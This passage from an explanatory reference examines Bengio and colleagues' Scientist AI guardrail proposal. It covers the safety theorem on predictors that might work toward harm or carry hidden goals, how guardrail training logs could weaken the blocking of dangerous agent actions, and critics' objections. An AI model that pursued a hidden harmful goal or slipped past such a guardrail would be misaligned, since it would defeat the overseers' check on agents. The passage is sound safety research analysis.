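The paper's main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that works toward a harmful event. To bound the probability of this, Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their training loss. They multiply the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group at the start of training by the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. They argue that both numbers should be small, because a harmful plan needs many mistakes that fit together and nothing in training rewards such a plan.

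Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose the guardrail must wrongly approve 100 messages per user to harm 100 users, and 1% of predictors with a given loss would make any particular one of these 10,000 mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$. They note that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

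The independence matters a lot because a single gap in training can cause many similar mistakes. For example, most of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health underestimated were one kind of asthma attack. A guardrail that had never learned how gradual flattery can harm a lonely person might likewise approve all 10,000 messages, even if it had no hidden goal. The probability of approving them all would then be closer to the chance of one gap than to $10^{-20{,}000}$. The theorem's small probabilities apply to predictors whose mistakes are scattered, which is a reason to include long, gradual harms in π.

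LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) excludes deliberate misuse and one-off honest mistakes from the safety case. A wrong answer to a rare question about a drug overdose is one such mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't protect the questions that get the least training. The coverage floor is the main part of the design that could protect them.

### Whether logs may set the training share

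A developer might want to record the guardrail's questions and train the next version on them in the same proportions. Two of the paper's rules are relevant to this plan. One forbids any training signal that rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The other requires π to treat certain possible futures alike.

In their replies to objections, Bengio and colleagues rule out using errors measured after release to choose between saved versions of a predictor. They allow later events into training only as ordinary records in a larger dataset for a new training run. They say attempts to manipulate future data bring no reward because the current run uses a fixed dataset. They don't discuss the similar question of whether logs may set π, so what follows is this reference's inference.

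Suppose agents propose 1,000 actions each of two kinds, A and B. The guardrail blocks 90% of A, which is usually dangerous, and 10% of B. If agents repeat only the proposals that passed, the next month's log has 100 of A and 900 of B, and the month after that has 10 and 810. A's share falls from 50% to 1.2%. If the developer copies these proportions in training, the next guardrail trains very little on A because the previous one was good at blocking it. The first bound on its loss for A becomes about 41 times looser.

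This probably doesn't break the first rule as written. Nobody ranks predictors by their effects, and the ideal answers stay the same because any π that covers all questions has the same ideal predictor. But training is always limited, so the new predictor's mistakes depend on how the old one's answers affected the world. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said there should be no two-way interaction between the AI and the world during training. Copying logs creates a slow interaction of this kind across several training runs, though not within a single run.

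New text in the dataset raises a similar worry, since people write it partly in response to earlier AI answers. But the predictor has to explain that text, and one possible explanation is that an earlier AI influenced the writer. The predictor doesn't have to explain a change in π, which only gives it more practice on some questions and less on others.

The second rule is stricter. Bengio and colleagues consider rearrangements of the future that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for all future coin tosses. They require π to give a question and its rearranged version the same share. Real users don't ask questions this evenly. If a log has 900 questions about whether a toss will come up heads and 100 about tails, a developer who copies those proportions breaks the rule, even if no earlier answer affected what people asked. Averaging the two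 counts to 500 each would satisfy it.

The rule applies to the floor as well. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down at random, and the two directions are symmetric. If reaching +10 is the harmful event, a floor for questions about +10 requires an equal share for questions about −10, which nobody cares about. Such symmetries are hard to find for real events, and according to the paper they are seldom as simple as swapping an event with its opposite. A developer could therefore break the rule without noticing.

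The simplest way to avoid the problem is to set π before release and leave it unchanged, basing it on dangerous situations written by experts, contexts generated in the guardrail's template, and logs from products that the predictor never influenced. The developer can still add logs collected after release to the dataset as records that someone asked a particular question on a particular date. If the developer does use those logs to adjust π, setting a fixed minimum weight for each dangerous kind of action would keep that kind in the next guardrail's training, even if the current guardrail has made it rare in the logs.

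### Critics and progress

Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the proposal, but two of their arguments apply to harm questions. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* examines the 2024 guardrail, which came with a proof that the estimated harm would, with high probability, be at least as high as the true harm. The proof requires the system's set of possible theories to include the true one. The critic objects that checking this condition means checking whether the system understands the world well enough to recognize danger, which is the problem the proof was supposed to solve.

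The 2026 paper still assumes that some available theory is correct, on the grounds that theories can use any natural language, mathematics or computer code. Its safety theorem measures harm by the posterior's probabilities rather than by what happens in the world, so the proof holds even if the posterior is wrong, but users need the posterior to be right. If the data contain no sign of some hazard, the ideal predictor may underestimate it, and training on a larger share of harm questions would only bring Q closer to that mistaken answer. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not establish whether the posterior recognizes the relevant hazards.

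The other argument, from *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, is that a model that only observes can't work out what causes what unless it acts in the world or makes causal assumptions. Every guardrail question is about cause and effect, since it asks what would happen if the system released an answer. One reply posted under the essay is that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The dataset would also contain records of other people's experiments, such as medical trials.

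However, the training data would contain few records of what happens when this predictor releases an answer, because the predictor would be new. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome and adding the results to the data. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the training questions as questions about what would follow if the predictor gave a certain answer, and they call evaluating them accurately an open problem. A developer could test this accuracy before release on cases with known effects, such as past public forecasts that moved a market.

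*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* concludes that the plan can't work as written, partly because a harmless predictor might answer a question about curing cancer with steps that include building an agent. The guardrail is meant to catch such an answer, so the plan again depends on how well the predictor judges harm. Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reports another criticism, that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because leading models are advancing fast and are expensive to match.

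So far the design is a list of requirements, without a finished algorithm for labeling the data, a specific loss or a value for the floor. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number in their safety theorem can be computed directly in practice. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. This search could refute the theorem's assumptions but not confirm them. They also suggest testing whether the predictor gives consistent answers when a question is paraphrased or translated.

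In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scale. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing for training and evaluating the core components. In November, Be Giant reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini. None of these accounts includes results from a trained predictor.

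The proposed tests also don't vary π. An inexpensive experiment could do so in a simulated world simple enough that the exact posterior can be calculated. Researchers could train copies of a small predictor with the minimum share of harm questions set at 0.1%, 1% and 50%, then count how often each copy approves a dangerous answer. They could repeat this over several generations, copying π from the previous guardrail's logs, to measure how quickly the blocked kinds of action disappear from training and whether a fixed minimum prevents it.
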